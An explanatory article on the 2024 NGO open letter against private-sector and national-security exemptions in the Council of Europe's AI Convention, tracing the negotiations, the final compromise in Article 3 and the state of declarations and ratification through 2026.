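# The 2024 NGO letter against exemptions in the Council of Europe AI Convention

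## What did the letter ask for, and who signed it?

The open letter "Do not water down our rights" was an appeal from a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and academics to the governments negotiating the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used. The Convention is the first legally binding international treaty on artificial intelligence. The coalition first published the letter in January 2024 and reissued it with more signatories on 5 March, days before the last round of talks. It wanted the Convention to cover the public and private sectors equally. It also wanted negotiators to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence, which would exclude a whole field without conditions or case-by-case justification. The Council of Europe adopted the Convention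 on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature on 5 September 2024.

### The Council of Europe and its committee on AI

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg with 46 member states. It is separate from the European Union (EU), although every EU country belongs to it. European governments founded it in 1949, and it is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. It has also produced treaties on cybercrime and data protection. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews about the AI negotiations, points out that these treaties gained influence well outside Europe. States on other continents can join such treaties, and several came to Strasbourg to help write the AI convention.

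A framework convention sets out general principles and obligations. Each party (a state, or in this case also the EU, that has agreed to be bound) implements them through its own laws, and later instruments can add detail. Because the text is so general, a good deal depends on the article that defines whom and what the treaty covers.

Preparations began in September 2019, when the Committee of Ministers, the organisation's governing body, set up a committee known as CAHAI to study whether a legal framework on AI was feasible and what it might contain. NGOs could speak there, submit text and join the working groups. CAHAI finished its recommendations in December 2021, and in 2022 a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), chaired by the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, took over to negotiate the treaty. Only the 46 member states could vote. Observer states, including the United States,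 Canada and Japan, also took part; the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* gives their eventual number as fourteen. The EU, UNESCO, the OECD, several technology companies and NGOs that the CAI had admitted as observers also had seats.

### Outside the drafting room

Observer status gave the NGOs less access than they had hoped. In September 2022 Schneider presented a first text, the "zero draft". At the same meeting, the CAI created a Drafting Group open only to potential parties to the treaty, as the secretariat recorded in the Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting* (2023). NGOs could still attend the plenary sessions, but not the meetings where governments worked on the wording.

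Six observer organisations wrote to Schneider in protest, asking for places in the group or, failing that, permission to observe. When the CAI considered the request in January 2023, four member states supported closer observation, according to the Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023), but the committee kept its rule. Schneider argued that involving many stakeholders had never meant opening every step of a negotiation to all of them. He instead offered a plenary before and after each drafting session, with new text and the reasons for it sent to all participants within days.

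There is some dispute over who wanted the closed group. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a report by the news site Euractiv that the United States had asked for it so that countries' positions would not become public. Euractiv added that the committee had never formally taken the decision, and that the secretariat had written it into the minutes as if it had. The Council of Europe's official list of decisions from September 2022 does include the Drafting Group, but this does little to answer a complaint that the minutes themselves were wrong. The question mattered little in practice after January 2023, when the CAI debated the arrangement and confirmed it.

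In *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) and their co-author Karine Caunes contrasted the new arrangement with the CAHAI years, when NGOs had sat in on all the meetings. Officials, by contrast, told Hoxtell that they wanted speed and frank talk between states, and that leaks had been complicating the negotiations. Drafting documents were confidential, so NGO delegates could not consult their own members about them, and the timetable left little room for comment. Even so, officials told Hoxtell that the NGOs' arguments affected governments' positions and some of the final language.

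### Two years of earlier demands

Civil society groups had made both of the letter's demands before. On 4 April 2022, the day the CAI first met, five organisations declared in their *Joint Civil Society Statement ahead of the Inaugural Meeting* (2022) that they would oppose any treaty that left out AI used for national security. They were mainly concerned about surveillance tools, which they argued discourage people from exercising their rights and most heavily affect groups already at risk of discrimination. They also worried about "dual use" systems, which have both civilian and military applications. A great many AI systems could fit that description, so excluding them might have greatly narrowed the treaty's scope. On 28 January 2023, seven organisations made the demand about companies in the *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023), which asked for the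 treaty to cover the public and private sectors without blanket exemptions.

The fullest version came on 4 July 2023. Eleven organisations, among them Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and the European consumer organisation BEUC, sent the CAI's chair and secretariat a letter headed *Negotiations of Council of Europe [Framework] Convention on AI, Rule of Law* (2023). They restated their support for a treaty and stressed its urgency. They also regretted their exclusion from the Drafting Group, which in their view broke the CAI's own terms of reference, and went on to list eight objectives. The first was a binding treaty that covers AI systems of both public and private entities and does not exempt national defence or national security. The other seven dealt with the strength of the obligations. The organisations wanted the treaty to:

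- treat rights as rights, and not restate them as mere principles;
- put international human rights law above domestic law;
- require impact assessments for public-sector and other high-risk systems;
- open those assessments to the public through a mandatory registry;
- set criteria for banning unacceptable systems;
- leave people's access to remedies unrestricted;
- provide independent oversight.

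Of these eight objectives, only the first survived into the open letter of 2024, where it became both demands.

### The draft on the table

The 2024 signatories were responding to the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 18 December (the December 2023 draft). The Council had issued an earlier consolidated working draft three days after the July letter, following the first reading of the text. The CAI completed a second reading in early December and, as Digital Watch's *9th Meeting of Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* notes, decided to publish the resulting draft. It was to be the basis for the third and final reading, and a disclaimer on the cover said that nothing in it prejudged the outcome. Square brackets and alternative options marked where governments still disagreed. The article on scope had three competing versions of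 how to treat private companies, followed by separate proposals on national security and on defence.

Both demands concerned passages that were still open. The CAI's steering group had listed scope and the security exemptions as unfinished on 12 January 2024, according to the Council of Europe's *9th Bureau Meeting* (2024). At the plenary later that month, Schneider asked delegations to leave the agreed text alone and look for compromises on the rest. But the steering group had also listed remedies and risk management as unfinished, and the NGOs had pressed for both in July, so timing does not fully explain why the letter left them out. The coalition may have dropped them because a short letter with two demands is easier for a wide coalition to sign.

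### The text of the letter

The *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024) first called on the negotiating states and the EU "to cover equally the public and private sectors". The signatories argued that private companies supply most AI systems and often use them too, so a human rights treaty that left companies out would miss much of the harm and leave people with little protection against systems prone to bias and manipulation. They warned of a "free pass" and a "blank check" for business.

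The letter mentions "Big Tech" once, as an example of the private companies that states might leave outside the convention's scope. The signatories named no company and made no allegation about lobbying. AlgorithmWatch was much blunter in *Europe’s Approach to AI regulation*, its press release accompanying the January version of the letter. It named OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and suggested that their public calls for regulation had been a clever strategy. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, thought it "very likely" that the millions of euros these companies spend on lobbying had helped to soften the rules, but he offered no evidence specific to the Strasbourg talks.

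The second demand was "to unequivocally reject blanket exemptions regarding national security and defence". The only reason the signatories gave was that nothing could justify an "unconditional waiving" of the legal safeguards that usually apply in these fields. They gave no examples. AlgorithmWatch gave some in March, arguing in *The Council of Europe’s Convention on AI* that a term as vague as national security could cover face recognition in public places, AI at borders and the scanning of social media profiles.

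One objection to this part of the letter is that leaving an activity out of a new treaty does not cancel older ones. The European Convention on Human Rights continues to bind its parties whatever the AI treaty covers. The chair and secretariat made a similar point about defence in September 2022. According to the Council of Europe, they explained that military matters fall outside the organisation's mandate under its founding Statute, and that this did not reduce existing human rights protection. The signatories did not address the point about the Statute. Their complaint holds on the narrower ground that a blanket exemption would withhold the additional protection written specifically for AI.

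The wording is also milder than in July 2023, when the NGOs asked for no exemption at all for defence or national security. The 2024 signatories rejected *blanket* exemptions and the *unconditional* loss of safeguards, which leaves room for a limited, conditional exemption. They may not have intended a change, since the July letter also used the phrase "blanket exemptions" when introducing its first objective. But a government could have granted a conditional exemption and claimed, with some justification, to have met the demand.

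The signatories blamed "some states" without naming any, though the United States was known to want private companies excluded from the treaty and the EU was known to want them included. The signatories also did not propose treaty wording or choose among the options in the December 2023 draft.

### Two appearances

The letter first appeared during the CAI's plenary of 23 to 26 January 2024. AlgorithmWatch announced it that week with more than 30 civil society organisations supporting it, and the European Broadcasting Union's notice, *Civil society coalition calls for a comprehensive AI Convention* (2024), gives the date as 25 January. The letter appeared again on 5 March, six days before the final plenary of 11 to 14 March. By then AlgorithmWatch counted more than 90 organisations.

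The letter's text seems to have changed little, if at all, as the list of signatories grew. An undated copy in *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators*, from the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, has the same wording as the March version but roughly half the signatories, which places it between January and March. The EBU's January summary mentions national security but not defence. This is weak evidence that the first version was different, because ARTICLE 19 also left out defence when it introduced a text that includes it.

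Two copies carry the date of 5 March. The one that AlgorithmWatch posted (2024) still invited further signatures, and nine more organisations had joined by the time of the fuller copy on the website of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). Among the nine were European Digital Rights, Statewatch and the Dutch group Bits of Freedom. A count of the names gives these totals:

| Version | Organisations | Individuals |
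|---|---|---|
| January 2024, as announced by AlgorithmWatch | more than 30 | not stated |
| Undated copy, ARTICLE 19 | 52 | 12 |
| 5 March 2024, AlgorithmWatch copy | 92 | 28 |
| 5 March 2024, ECNL copy | 101 | 29 |

The letter is easy to confuse with another open letter from the same month, January 2024. According to CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*, CAIDP sponsored that letter and hundreds of AI experts signed it.

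### Initiators and signatories

Four organisations started the letter, according to *Open letter to Council of Europe's AI Convention negotiators*, a statement by DARE network, one of the signatories. They were the Conference of INGOs, which represents international NGOs within the Council of Europe; CAIDP, which assesses governments' AI policies; AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated decision-making and has a Swiss branch; and ECNL, which works on the law affecting civil society. The first three had observed the CAI from the start, and ECNL acted as the Conference's expert there, according to ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023). Of the eleven organisations behind the July 2023 letter, all but BEUC and ALLAI signed again in 2024.

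Digital rights and civil liberties groups such as Access Now, the Panoptykon Foundation and Liberty make up much of the list. The media signatories include the EBU, which represents public broadcasters, the European Federation of Journalists and Reporters Without Borders. The European Federation of Public Service Unions also signed, as did EUROMIL, an umbrella body for military staff associations and trade unions and a striking signatory to a demand about defence. Organisations of refugees, sex workers, Muslim students, women lawyers and investors signed too. Some signatories come from countries outside the Council of Europe, including Bangladesh, India, Lebanon, Mexico and Peru. More than a dozen are Swiss, and AlgorithmWatch CH's *The Council of Europe’s Convention on AI* pressed Switzerland, as chair of the talks, to drop its "wait-and-see attitude".

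DARE, a network for human rights education, was one of the few signatories that explained their decision in public. It feared that companies would sell AI systems to schools without much regard for human rights, and it looked to the Council of Europe because it thought the EU too often weighed those rights against the digital market.

The total of 101 somewhat overstates the number of independent signatories. AlgorithmWatch and its Swiss branch signed separately, as did the German and Swiss Wikimedia associations. Seven of the 29 individuals, including Rotenberg and Hickok, held office in an organisation that had also signed. Most of the others were academics, including Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School, Sandra Wachter of Oxford, Philipp Hacker of the European University Viadrina and Natali Helberger of the University of Amsterdam. Of these four, only Helberger is listed on the earlier ARTICLE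 19 copy.

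## Who wanted the exemptions, and how did the final talks settle them?

The two exemptions the letter opposed had different sponsors. The United States led the push to exempt private companies from the Convention, with support from the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, opposed that exemption. The Commission did insist on an exclusion for national security, which the United States argued against.

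The most detailed account of the bargaining is Hoxtell's, written for the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank. It draws on documents, press reports and seven anonymous interviews from July and August 2025, more than a year after the talks ended. The interviewees were a government participant, two members of the CAI's steering group, an AI expert, and one representative each of the Commission, civil society and business. They can explain what their own side wanted and why it gave way, but they are less useful for working out who persuaded whom. Much of the material on American motives comes from the one government participant, whose country Hoxtell does not name. Hoxtell also relied on Euractiv's reporting at the time for some of the negotiating positions, so the two sources are not always independent where they agree.

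### The American proposal

From the beginning, the United States said it could accept binding rules only for the public sector. It also seems to have wanted only governments to do the drafting. ICC Sweden's *ICC Report 3rd CoE CAI Meeting* (2023), a business group's account of the talks, attributes the idea of a closed Drafting Group to the United States. This supports Euractiv's side of that dispute. According to Hoxtell, the Commission at first favoured open drafting but gave way when some EU governments sided with the United States and the United Kingdom.

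At the plenary of 31 May to 2 June 2023, the Americans proposed treaty text on private companies. Euractiv's *From EU’s AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down* (2023) quotes a proposal that any party may "declare the extent to which this Convention shall apply" beyond AI designed, developed or used by the state or on its behalf. The treaty would then cover private companies only where a government opted to include them. The minutes in the Council of Europe's *6th Plenary Meeting* (2023) match Euractiv's dates but do not mention the proposal. This is only weak evidence against the story, since the CAI's minutes rarely record which country proposed what.

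The main alternative was an opt-out, under which the treaty would cover companies unless a government chose to exclude them. Either model would have let the United States leave its own companies out, but an opt-out would have required governments to exclude them openly, in a human rights treaty, which Euractiv expected to embarrass Washington.

Accounts differ slightly on who backed the United States. Euractiv named the UK, Canada and Israel in June 2023, while Hoxtell and CADE name the UK, Canada and Japan. Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists all four countries. The UK is a member of the Council of Europe and had a vote, but the summary treats it as an observer.

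### Why so many governments accepted a flexible text

Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and the Biden administration could act only within existing law. Its executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. According to Hoxtell, US negotiators therefore had no domestic framework on which to base promises about companies, and they did not want to act before Congress did. They could accept obligations for companies working on behalf of public agencies, because Congress had already given the executive the power to set terms for contractors.

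Many European governments had their own reasons to be flexible. Hoxtell names eight EU governments, among them France, Germany, Ireland and Romania, that joined the Commission in putting wide membership ahead of an ambitious text. The EU was also completing its AI Act, which places obligations on both public and private bodies. EU officials expected compliance with the Act to satisfy the treaty as well, so they had little to lose at home from a weaker treaty. CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty* reports that all of these governments except Romania supported the limited scope itself. This is a stronger claim than Hoxtell's, since a government could want the Americans to join and still prefer an opt-out.

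Like the letter's signatories, critics replied that most AI is in private hands. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI), an observer at the talks, warned that treating companies differently would leave a large gap in protection. The AI Act does not fill that gap everywhere, because 19 of the Council of Europe's 46 members are outside the EU. Other critics questioned why an American legal problem should shape every country's obligations. In a letter to US Secretary of State Antony Blinken, which the Council of Europe quoted in April 2024, they suggested that the United States take an exception to any provision that conflicted with its law and let other countries keep the safeguards.

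This last argument is persuasive about the treaty's content but less so about the politics. An exception for the United States is close to an opt-out, and the Americans had already made clear they did not want to be seen exempting their companies.

### Competing letters

The NGO letter was one of several appeals about the exemptions. CAIDP, which had helped start the letter, also ran its own campaign. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), the group was seeking support for a "citizens declaration" on 23 January, the day the plenary opened. CADE reported that CAIDP's separate open letter that month urged negotiators not "to abdicate our rights".

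CADE's *Canadian civil society and experts rally against private sector carve-outs* describes how Canadian groups and academics urged their government, a US ally, to reject any exemption for private companies. They addressed the *Open Letter Urges Government of Canada to Reject Private Sector Carve-Out* to five federal ministers and copied in opposition leaders, parliamentary committees and most of the country's privacy commissioners and ombudsmen. Their appeal was more targeted than the NGO letter, which went to all the negotiating states.

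American technology associations wanted the opposite. On 24 January, SIIA (2024), the Software and Information Industry Association, joined the Chamber of Progress and the Developers Alliance in asking Blinken not to endorse binding requirements for private companies. They argued that:

- Congress and the state legislatures were still debating hundreds of AI bills, and elected American lawmakers should decide;
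- new treaty obligations could conflict with the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made to the White House;
- European governments might use the treaty against American companies, as the associations believed the EU had done with its Digital Markets Act, under which five of the six "gatekeeper" companies were American and none was European.

The first point was close to the US government's own position. But the associations overstated it when they warned of handing regulatory authority to "an unelected European body". The treaty would bind the United States only if it chose to ratify, and each party would implement it through its own laws. Also, the Digital Markets Act is an EU law, not a Council of Europe one, although EU countries make up more than half of the Council's members.

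*Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts*, a Politico news item that SIIA reposted, describes the industry letter as a response to CAIDP's. Its headline reverses the industry's position, since the associations wanted a carveout for the private sector.

Companies were much quieter in Strasbourg. Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Telefónica were among the participants, but Hoxtell found that business representatives gave little input because they realised early on that the treaty would not create direct obligations for them. Their attendance at plenaries fell considerably after July 2023. At least for the meetings themselves, this does not support AlgorithmWatch's suspicion that corporate lobbying had softened the rules. It is little evidence about lobbying in national capitals, such as the letter to Blinken.

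### From the January stalemate to the March compromise

The Commission was preparing to resist the American plan before the January plenary, according to Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector*. As a concession, it offered what the National Law Review describes as a time-limited right to opt out of certain obligations, with the public and private sectors both covered by default. Delegations had already discussed whether to add an opt-out to the options on scope in December 2023, as the Council of Europe's *8th Plenary Meeting* (2023) records.

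The offer did not produce a deal. Akin reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the UK threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies, and that the plenary ended in stalemate. Akin's page is dated 10 January, which must be wrong because the meeting ran from 23 to 26 January. The official minutes, in the Council of Europe's *9th Plenary Meeting* (2024), confirm those dates and list the treaty's scope among the subjects debated, but they name no countries and do not mention a deadlock.

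The draft sent to delegations before the final plenary contained new opt-out clauses. One set strict conditions and would still have required a state that opted out to address the risks from private companies. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic parliamentarian who followed the talks for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, would have preferred full coverage but considered this version acceptable.

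As the final plenary opened on 11 March, a member of the EU's own delegation also criticised the draft. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, warned in a public statement that the treaty could become "a missed opportunity" (EDPS, 2024). It argued that covering only public authorities would contradict the CAI's instructions to write a "transversal" treaty, meaning one that applies across sectors. It also regretted the lack of "red lines" prohibiting the most dangerous uses of AI. It did not mention the national security exclusion, which the EU itself wanted.

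The Drafting Group reached its compromise during that final week. Every party must address the risks from private companies' AI, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and must announce its choice in a declaration. The plenary then approved the text, according to the Council of Europe's *10th Plenary Meeting* (2024). ENNHRI read out a statement of concern about the text's contents and the way the committee had examined them, and CAIDP joined it. Ævarsdóttir also complained, writing for the Council of Europe, that the compromise on scope had reached the plenary with no time for meaningful debate.

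Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in prevailed. That fairly describes the treaty's detailed obligations, which apply to private companies only if a government decides they should. But the Commission did win a requirement in the final text that each government state its approach to companies and later report on it. Under the American proposal of June 2023, a government could have said nothing about companies. The United States could sign without openly exempting its companies, and did so in September 2024. Hoxtell thought it "highly unlikely" that the Trump administration would ratify. If that proves correct, the other negotiators will have weakened the treaty to keep a country that never became a party, although the flexible text may still attract others.

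### National security: the EU's condition

The Commission's position on national security followed from the AI Act. Its 2021 proposal for the Act excluded military uses but did not explicitly exempt national security. EU governments objected because they regard security as a matter for each country, and the final Act excludes both. The governments then gave the Commission no mandate to include national security in the treaty, its representative told Hoxtell.

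American officials wanted the Convention to cover national security. Any government can apply to join, and they reasoned that obligations on security agencies would keep out countries such as China that were unwilling to accept them. They also feared that an exclusion would give governments an excuse to ignore the treaty. Hoxtell attributes this account to the government participant and the civil society representative. The account is plausible, but the United States never had to show that it would accept such obligations for its own agencies, because the EU kept its position and the Americans eventually conceded. The EU therefore largely agreed with the letter's signatories about companies but opposed them on security.

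### The Parliamentary Assembly's opinion

The Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, must give an opinion before the Committee of Ministers adopts a treaty. It received the text on 20 March 2024. Ævarsdóttir was the rapporteur, and the Council of Europe published her committee's draft opinion on 16 April. The committee regretted that the treaty did not cover public and private actors "to an equal extent" and called the result a "significant loophole". It added that states already have a duty under human rights law to protect people from abuses by companies.

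The committee did not propose an amendment on this point, because Ævarsdóttir thought it unrealistic to reopen the deal. Instead, it asked all member states to commit, in their declarations, to applying the treaty's obligations to companies in full. But two of its eleven proposed amendments would have removed the exclusions for national security and defence. In their place, a new clause would have let a party restrict the treaty's application only where necessary to protect those interests, and only while respecting international law and democratic institutions. The other amendments included protection for whistleblowers, a reference to human review of AI decisions, and a firmer duty to ban or limit uses incompatible with human rights.

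Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour* reports that the Assembly voted unanimously for the Convention on 18 April but regretted the imbalance between the public and private sectors. The ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. They did not accept the amendments on security and defence. The Council of Europe's adoption notice, which CAIDP reproduces, still described both exclusions. It also said that parties must "assess the need" for bans, the weaker wording that the committee had wanted to replace.

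### Did the letter change the text?

Hoxtell does not credit the letter with any change to the treaty, and the official minutes contain no such attribution. Hoxtell does credit civil society in general with three gains: the requirement for impact assessments, some language on the environment in the treaty's explanatory report, and a phrase in the national security exclusion about respecting international law and democratic institutions. The first two were not among the letter's requests.

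The third is closer to what the signatories wanted, but the evidence is thin. Hoxtell's source for it is an interview with the civil society representative, who had an interest in claiming a success. Ævarsdóttir's account for the Council of Europe suggests that one option in the December 2023 draft already included the condition about international law, so it would predate the letter. The words about democratic institutions may have been added later, while the letter was circulating, but nobody has linked the two.

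The main ideas in the final compromise on companies also predated the letter. The Commission already wanted the convention to cover the private sector, and delegations had already discussed an opt-out. The letter may have strengthened the Commission's position, but the United States and its allies had much more leverage because they threatened not to sign.

The letter's demands appear most clearly in the Parliamentary Assembly, where Ævarsdóttir quoted both in her report. But other appeals may have mattered more there. The Conference of INGOs, one of the letter's initiators, separately asked the Assembly to treat national security as a ground for limited restrictions, which is close to what her committee proposed. According to CAIDP, civil society groups had recommended the same approach in September 2023, four months before the letter first appeared.

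## Does the adopted treaty cover private companies equally?

The treaty does not cover private companies and public authorities equally. Each party must apply the whole Convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each party must also address the risks from other companies' AI, but it can decide whether the Convention's detailed obligations extend to them. By late October 2026, only three of the 21 signatories had announced a decision.

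### Three options in the December 2023 draft

The adopted Convention places its obligations on states, so covering companies means requiring states to regulate them. Vladislava Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, notes in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the first drafts applied to public and private actors alike. The drafts also used terms such as "AI provider" and "AI user", and in her reading would have regulated companies directly. The negotiators removed this language in July 2023, along with several specific rights for people affected by AI, including a right to human review.

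The Council of Europe's December 2023 draft then offered three versions of the article on scope:

- **Option A** applied the Convention to all AI activities with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, whoever carried them out.
- **Option B** applied it to public authorities and entities acting on their behalf. For private entities, each party would "take appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention".
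- **Option C** started with the same general scope as Option A but added two unequal duties later in the treaty. States would have to ensure that public authorities met the Convention's requirements, but would only have to "address progressively" the risks and impacts from private entities.

Only Option A would clearly have met the letter's first demand. Option C's text covered both sectors, but a government could have used the word "progressively" to delay action on companies for years.

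The adopted text most resembles Option B, because it deals with the public sector first and then sets a separate duty for companies. Much of that duty's wording comes from Option C. The negotiators dropped "progressively", which makes the duty more immediate. But they also dropped the link to the Convention's own requirements, which Options B and C both included in some form. A party's measures need only conform with the treaty's "object and purpose". None of the three options mentioned a declaration, which became a central part of the final compromise.

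### Public authorities and their contractors

Article 3(1)(a) of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to apply the Convention to AI activities by public authorities "or private actors acting on their behalf". The Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024) gives both terms a broad meaning. The negotiators prepared the report alongside the treaty, and lawyers use it to work out what the negotiators meant, but it is not an authoritative interpretation.

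According to the report, public authorities include national, regional and municipal bodies, as well as private persons exercising official powers. Companies act on an authority's behalf when, for example, they work for it under contract or provide public services. A company's assessment of benefit claims for a city would therefore fall under Article 3(1)(a), but its credit checks for a bank would not.

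The boundary is sometimes unclear. Stoyanova points out that the treaty and the report use several different phrases for the link between company and state, and that lawyers disagree about what counts as a public power. The more broadly a government reads these phrases, the fewer companies are affected by its decision about the rest of the private sector.

### The duty on other companies, step by step

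Article 3(1)(b) first requires each party to "address risks and impacts" arising from the AI activities of all other private actors. Under the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, a party must adopt or maintain legislative, administrative or other measures, not just acknowledge a risk. But it does not necessarily need new legislation, and the report expressly accepts "administrative and voluntary measures".

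Each party chooses how to fulfil this duty. It can apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to private actors. These chapters contain most of the Convention's substance, including non-discrimination, privacy, transparency, remedies and risk management. Alternatively, it can take "other appropriate measures". The treaty does not define these, although the Explanatory Report's general discussion of implementation mentions guidance, industry agreements that support self-regulation, and court rulings.

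That discussion covers the whole Convention, so even a party that applies the chapters to companies can rely partly on non-binding measures. Stoyanova therefore finds the two choices hard to tell apart, but they still differ in what a government has to achieve. Chapter IV, for example, requires an effective way for people to complain to an authority, and enough information for them to contest a decision. A government that chooses other measures could issue guidance to companies without providing either, unless its existing human rights obligations required them.

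Each party must announce its choice in a declaration when it signs or ratifies. The treaty lets parties amend their declarations "at any time". According to the Explanatory Report, the drafters expected that governments that had not applied the chapters to companies would develop their approach as their regulation evolved. But nothing in the article prevents a government from withdrawing coverage it had promised.

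Finally, a party may not use this flexibility to limit its existing international human rights obligations. This restriction matters most for members of the Council of Europe, because the European Convention on Human Rights already requires them to protect people from private actors in some situations. But it adds little to the new treaty, since Article 21 protects existing rights in similar terms.

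Two other provisions limit a government's discretion over how it covers private companies. Each party must report on its measures for the public and private sectors within two years of joining, and the Conference of the Parties, where governments will review the treaty's operation, can examine the effects of declarations. Article 26 requires independent oversight of compliance with the Convention. Because this article is in Chapter VII, a party cannot avoid it by declining to apply Chapters II to VI to companies.

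The treaty allows no reservation against the duty on companies, but federal countries, such as the United States, Canada and Switzerland, may reserve the right to take on obligations in line with their internal division of powers. If a matter belongs to states or provinces that have no constitutional duty to legislate, the federal government need only inform them of the relevant provisions and encourage them to act.

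### Is this an opt-in or an opt-out?

Some commentators read Article 3(1)(b) as an opt-in, which leaves companies out unless a government includes them, while others read it as an opt-out, which covers companies unless a government excludes them.

Karolína Babická and Cristina Giacomin of the International Commission of Jurists write in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, an article on the blog Opinio Juris, that the Convention does not cover private actors "by default", which is close to calling their coverage an opt-in. The children's rights organisation 5Rights, an observer at the talks, wrote in *AI Treaty recognises child rights, fails on corporate oversight* (2024) that states could decide "whether to exclude private actors", which is closer to an opt-out. Stoyanova uses neither label and argues that the Convention regulates companies indirectly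 whichever choice a state makes, because the state must always address the risks companies create.

The opt-in reading, which Hoxtell shares, best fits the detailed obligations, because the article does not apply them to companies automatically if a government makes no declaration. But neither label fits the underlying duty to address risks, which binds every party. 5Rights' description is therefore too strong, although a government that relied on weak voluntary measures could come close to excluding companies in practice.

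Babická and Giacomin also argue that neither the treaty nor the Explanatory Report clarifies what "other appropriate measures" can be. This is not quite right, since the report names administrative and voluntary measures. Their concern about legal certainty is still reasonable, because the report sets no minimum level of protection. Without one, it would be difficult to show that a government had done too little.

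Global Partners Digital, another observer that had campaigned for equal coverage, reached a similar view in *The world's first treaty on AI* (2024), published less than three weeks after the talks ended. It considered the compromise better than a full exclusion but "unsatisfactory", and expected that some governments might settle for non-binding codes or self-regulation. It encouraged campaigners to press for full coverage in each country. 5Rights and the Opinio Juris article also called on governments to use their declarations to apply the same obligations to the public and private sectors.

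### Three declarations from 21 signatories

Few governments have done so. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch government's Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed three Article 3 declarations:

| Signatory | Date of declaration | Choice for private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5 September 2024 | Apply Chapters II to VI |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025 | Take other appropriate measures |
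| EU | 15 May 2026 | Apply Chapters II to VI through the AI Act |

Norway's declaration is the simplest and comes closest to the letter's demand. Ukraine largely repeated the treaty's wording and did not specify its measures, so its declaration gives companies and the public little idea what to expect.

The EU's declaration has more conditions than Norway's. It covers companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, whereas the Convention covers the whole life of a system, including its design and development. A company that develops a system in the EU only for sale elsewhere might therefore fall outside the declaration.

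The EU will also implement the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU legislation, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), by which EU governments approved ratification. The decision describes the scope and content of the Convention and the Act as coinciding "to a large extent", which leaves room for gaps, possibly in how they handle risk. The Act places its more demanding duties on systems it classifies as high-risk, while the Convention has no fixed risk categories and calls for states to match their measures to the severity and probability of harm.

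The declaration depends on the AI Act, so amending the Act could change the protection the declaration offers even if its text stays the same. In March 2026, committees of Germany's upper house examined a Commission proposal for such changes, intended to simplify the Act's implementation, according to the Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026). If amendments delay or narrow companies' duties, the EU will have to show that its other laws are enough to meet the Convention's requirements.

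The remaining 18 signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, which had pressed for the exemption. A government can wait until ratification to make its declaration, so none of them has missed a deadline.

### Why the Convention is not yet in force

None of these declarations has legal effect under the Convention yet. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and by late October 2026 it had one. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had consented on 11 March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

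The Council of Europe's publicity could give a different impression. One leaflet refers to "a global framework in place" and describes implementation as the next step. It also counts all the G7 members among the signatories, although France, Germany and Italy take part only through the EU.

EU governments have decided that only the EU, and not its 27 countries, should become a party, which makes the missing ratifications harder to obtain. The EU's own ratification does not count towards the three required from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. Those three must therefore come from the 19 members outside the EU, of which 15 have signed. Albania was the most recent to sign, on 15 June (Council of Europe, 2026).

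Under the EU's fallback plan, the Commission should propose that EU countries join individually if the EU cannot obtain 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties. But the parties will settle the voting rules only after the Convention enters into force, so the plan is unlikely to help bring it into force.

The Convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts with the last required ratification. Even if all the missing ratifications arrived in December 2026, it would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

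### Switzerland's plans

Switzerland has said more about its plans than most signatories that have not made a declaration. Its government decided in February 2025 to ratify and is now preparing a draft law. Fintech News reported that the draft was due by the end of 2026 and that the rules would apply primarily to state actors. The Swiss OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a government page updated on 28 October, now schedules public consultation for spring 2027, so ratification will probably take some time.

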